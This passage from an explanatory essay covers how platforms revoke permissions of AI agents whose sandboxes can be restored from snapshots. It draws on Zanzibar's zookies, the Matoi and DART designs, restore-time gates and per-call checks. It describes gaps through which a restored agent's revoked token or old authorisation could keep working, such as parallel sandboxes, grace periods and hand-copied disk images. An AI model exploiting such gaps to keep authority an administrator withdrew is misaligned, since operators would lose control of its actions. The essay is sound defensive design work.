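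For a revoked permission, this false alarm is useful because the restored agent cannot renew its access unnoticed. But rotation may not detect the restore of a recent snapshot. If someone starts a second sandbox from it before the agent has exchanged R1, both sandboxes hold R1 and the authority still accepts it. Whichever uses R1 first gets R2, and the authority detects the duplicate only when the other tries to renew. With 60-minute access tokens, that could take an hour.

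Some authorities accept the old refresh token for a short time after replacing it, so that a lost reply doesn't disconnect the client. A thief can also use the old token during this grace period. Lengthening the period to cover restores would be unwise, because an operator may restore a snapshot that is days old, and a thief could then have days to use a stolen token. Platforms can instead leave refresh tokens out of snapshots and have each restored agent request access again, so that routine repairs are less likely to set off the authority's theft alarms.

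### Zanzibar and outdated copies of permissions

A service may contact the authority and still get an outdated answer, because large authorities keep copies of their records in many places. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres, Burrows and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's authorisation system, which has to deal with this across its data centres, and calls the danger the "new enemy" problem.

In one example from the Zanzibar paper, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add new content to it. If Zanzibar checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before his removal, Bob can read the new content. The copy is only slightly out of date, but it exposes content that Alice meant to keep from Bob by removing him first.

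Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token called a zookie, which encodes a time:

1. Before Charlie saves the new content, the application asks Zanzibar to check his permission.
2. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie with a time later than Bob's removal.
3. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
4. When Bob tries to open that version, the application sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which must use permission data at least as recent as the time in it.

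A zookie sets only a minimum freshness for the data, so Zanzibar can answer most requests from a nearby copy. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar handled millions of checks per second, with 95% taking less than 10 milliseconds, and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. Central permission checks can be fast enough for ordinary requests, at least at a company with Google's resources.

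A refund service could use the same method. If the authority returned a zookie for the 11:00 revocation and the service attached it to later checks of the agent's permission, those checks would not use the 10:55 data. The service would have to store the zookie outside the agent's sandbox, because restoring the sandbox would replace it with an older one and allow checks to use older permission data.

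What the zookie was attached to would also matter. If the service stored one with each order, an order created at 09:30 would have a zookie from before the revocation. A check on that order could then still use 10:55 data and let the agent refund it. In the document example, an old version with an old zookie is less of a problem, because Bob was allowed to read that version when Charlie saved it. A refund is a new action on an old order, so the check has to use data at least as recent as the latest revocation.

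### Matoi: reusable evidence and live authority

To check every action in full, an agent platform may have to look up a number and also work out what the action will do, such as whether a workflow that issues a refund will also send data elsewhere. In *Matoi*, an October preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Wang (2026) proposes saving this analysis for reuse while checking the permission again each time.

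In Wang's example, a support workflow refunds $73 and notifies an internal helpdesk. The original grant allows refunds up to $100, and the current policy allows up to $80. If someone changes the colour theme of the dashboard, Matoi can reuse its analysis because the theme has no effect on the workflow. If an administrator lowers the limit to $40, the analysis is still correct, but the refund is no longer allowed. The permitted actions at time t are

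B(t) = S ∩ R(t) ∩ L,

where S is what the workflow requests, R(t) is what the current policy allows and L is what the original grant allowed. Restoring an old analysis or an old grant cannot add anything that R(t) excludes.

Matoi repeats the permission check when the action takes effect. Suppose the platform approves a request under generation g of the permissions, where a generation number works like an epoch. An administrator then changes the permissions, which raises the number to g + 1. If the platform checked only at approval, a delayed request could still go through. In Matoi's design, the service that carries out the action compares the numbers again and rejects the request.

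Wang tested this with a simulated payment service that kept permissions and payments in one database, so it could check a permission and record a payment in a single step. Wang ran 21 scenarios repeatedly, for a total of 1,260 runs on a Mac and 1,260 on a cloud server. In the 60 Mac runs where a revocation arrived between the refund and the notification, the refund stood and the service blocked the notification. All the results matched the outcomes Wang had specified in advance, which shows that the prototype followed its design in the scenarios Wang had chosen. The test did not measure how often the prototype would fail in real use.

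Wang says a hash of the current values is not enough to show that a permission has remained in force, because a value can change and change back. Matoi would need a lasting history or a number that only rises. The early prototype compared current values, so restoring the earlier ones could make an old, unexpired authorisation usable again. For example, if an administrator suspended the refund agent at 11:00 and reactivated it at 11:30, its 09:00 authorisation could work again. Wang found this limitation in the source code and did not test it as a separate scenario. In a later version of the store for saved analyses, restoring old values can make an analysis usable again without restoring the permission.

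Even with a rising number, Matoi can check the permission just before sending a request to a company it doesn't control, but it cannot recall the request afterwards. In a trial with GitHub, a website for sharing code, Wang could not establish a limit on how long GitHub might take to act, so an administrator who revokes the permission a second after the request leaves may be too late. Wang lists revocation after a process has claimed an action among the remaining problems. Only the receiving service can close the gap between the check and the action, by checking the current permission in the same step as it acts.

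In a later comparison with identical inputs, reusing the analysis reduced the total cost by only 3.49% in JavaScript and 1.79% in Python.

### A gate at restore time or a check at every call

A platform can also check a checkpoint before restoring it. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when an agent may roll back one failed part of a task and keep the rest. In the paper's example, an assistant finds a meeting time in one step and sends invitations in the next, but the first step turns out to have used outdated calendars. The software can roll back that step alone, but the invitations have already gone out and may give a time that the new search rejects.

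DART considers only checkpoints at points in the task that developers have reviewed. Each point has to pass four tests:

- The software can identify exactly which part of the task the point belongs to.
- That part has reached a complete result that it can hand to the next one.
- Resuming from the point won't rerun unrelated work.
- The developers' policy allows a rollback past any outside effects.

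DART then rules out any rollback that would change a result that a later, completed part has already used. It restores the latest checkpoint that meets all the conditions. If none does, it blocks the partial rollback and reruns the whole task. For an agent that has already paid a refund, a full rerun is safe only if the refund service detects the repeated payment.

Yang and colleagues report that DART recovered correctly in every tested case where later steps had used the failed result, while the ordinary partial restore failed. They also prove that software which allows every technically possible partial rollback will sometimes produce an invalid run in such cases. A check across five kinds of task found that DART allowed no unsafe rollbacks. *AgentRewind* (2026), which proposes a rival recovery system, points out that DART relies on explicit control flow and defined recovery points, which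 limits its use for open-ended agents.

None of DART's conditions checks whether the agent still has the permissions in the checkpoint. Its policy on outside effects is fixed before the run, so a revocation at 11:00 would not change it. A platform could add the epoch check as another condition and, before restoring a checkpoint, remove every credential whose e no longer equals E.

Unlike a check by the refund service, such a gate can correct the agent's saved approvals and settings before the model reads them, and stop the agent from starting a task it can no longer finish. ACRFence serves a similar purpose for repeated actions by either replaying an earlier response or declaring a fork. A gate also adds less overhead, because most agents restore far less often than they call tools.

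A gate that checks for revoked permissions at restore time protects only the restores that pass through it. An operator who copies an old disk image back by hand bypasses it, as does a second sandbox that someone started earlier. The gate also misses any revocation made after the restore. If the refund service checks the revocation record at every call, it covers all these cases, because the result doesn't depend on how the agent got its token.

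The extra load is manageable in many systems. If 1,000 agents each make one call per second, checking every call takes 1,000 lookups per second. Caching each agent's answer for 30 seconds reduces this to about 33 per second. A company that can build only a restore gate or a per-call check should therefore start with the per-call check for irreversible actions. A restore gate is still worthwhile where the agent itself decides whether an approval applies, since the refund service cannot check a manager's agreement that exists only in the agent's memory.

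### When the authority is unreachable

Checking with the authority at every call makes every protected action depend on it. An authority that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and a refund service that refuses unchecked requests issues no refunds during those hours.

Accepting unchecked requests keeps the refund service running, but it lets anyone who can block the service's connection to the authority make a revoked token work again until it expires, even without access to the authority's records. The same failure may also take down the authority and lead to the restore, since an operator repairing a failed data centre may bring back old agents while the authority is still down.

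Short-lived tokens also depend on the authority, but only at renewal. Suppose agents hold 60-minute tokens, renew them only when they expire, and have expiry times spread evenly over the hour. After a 15-minute outage, a quarter of the agents have no valid token. With five-minute tokens, every agent would have lost its valid token within five minutes. Renewing earlier gives agents more time to get through an outage, but doesn't change the maximum time an agent can keep its access after a revocation.

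The refund service could let agents look up an order's status if their last revocation check was up to ten minutes old, but require one less than 30 seconds old for refunds. During an outage, it could still accept refunds of up to $20 each, keeping its own count of the total and stopping at a set limit. A revoked agent might then issue a few small refunds, but the company would know the most it could lose.

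Wang's design requires a similar decision in advance. If a service cannot check the current permission when it acts, the operator must either state how long a revoked permission may keep working or exclude that service from automatic reuse. When information about what an action will do is missing, the design defaults to a review instead of allowing the action. A review delays a customer's refund, but for an agent that shuts down overheating equipment, waiting could be more dangerous than acting on a permission that an administrator may have withdrawn.
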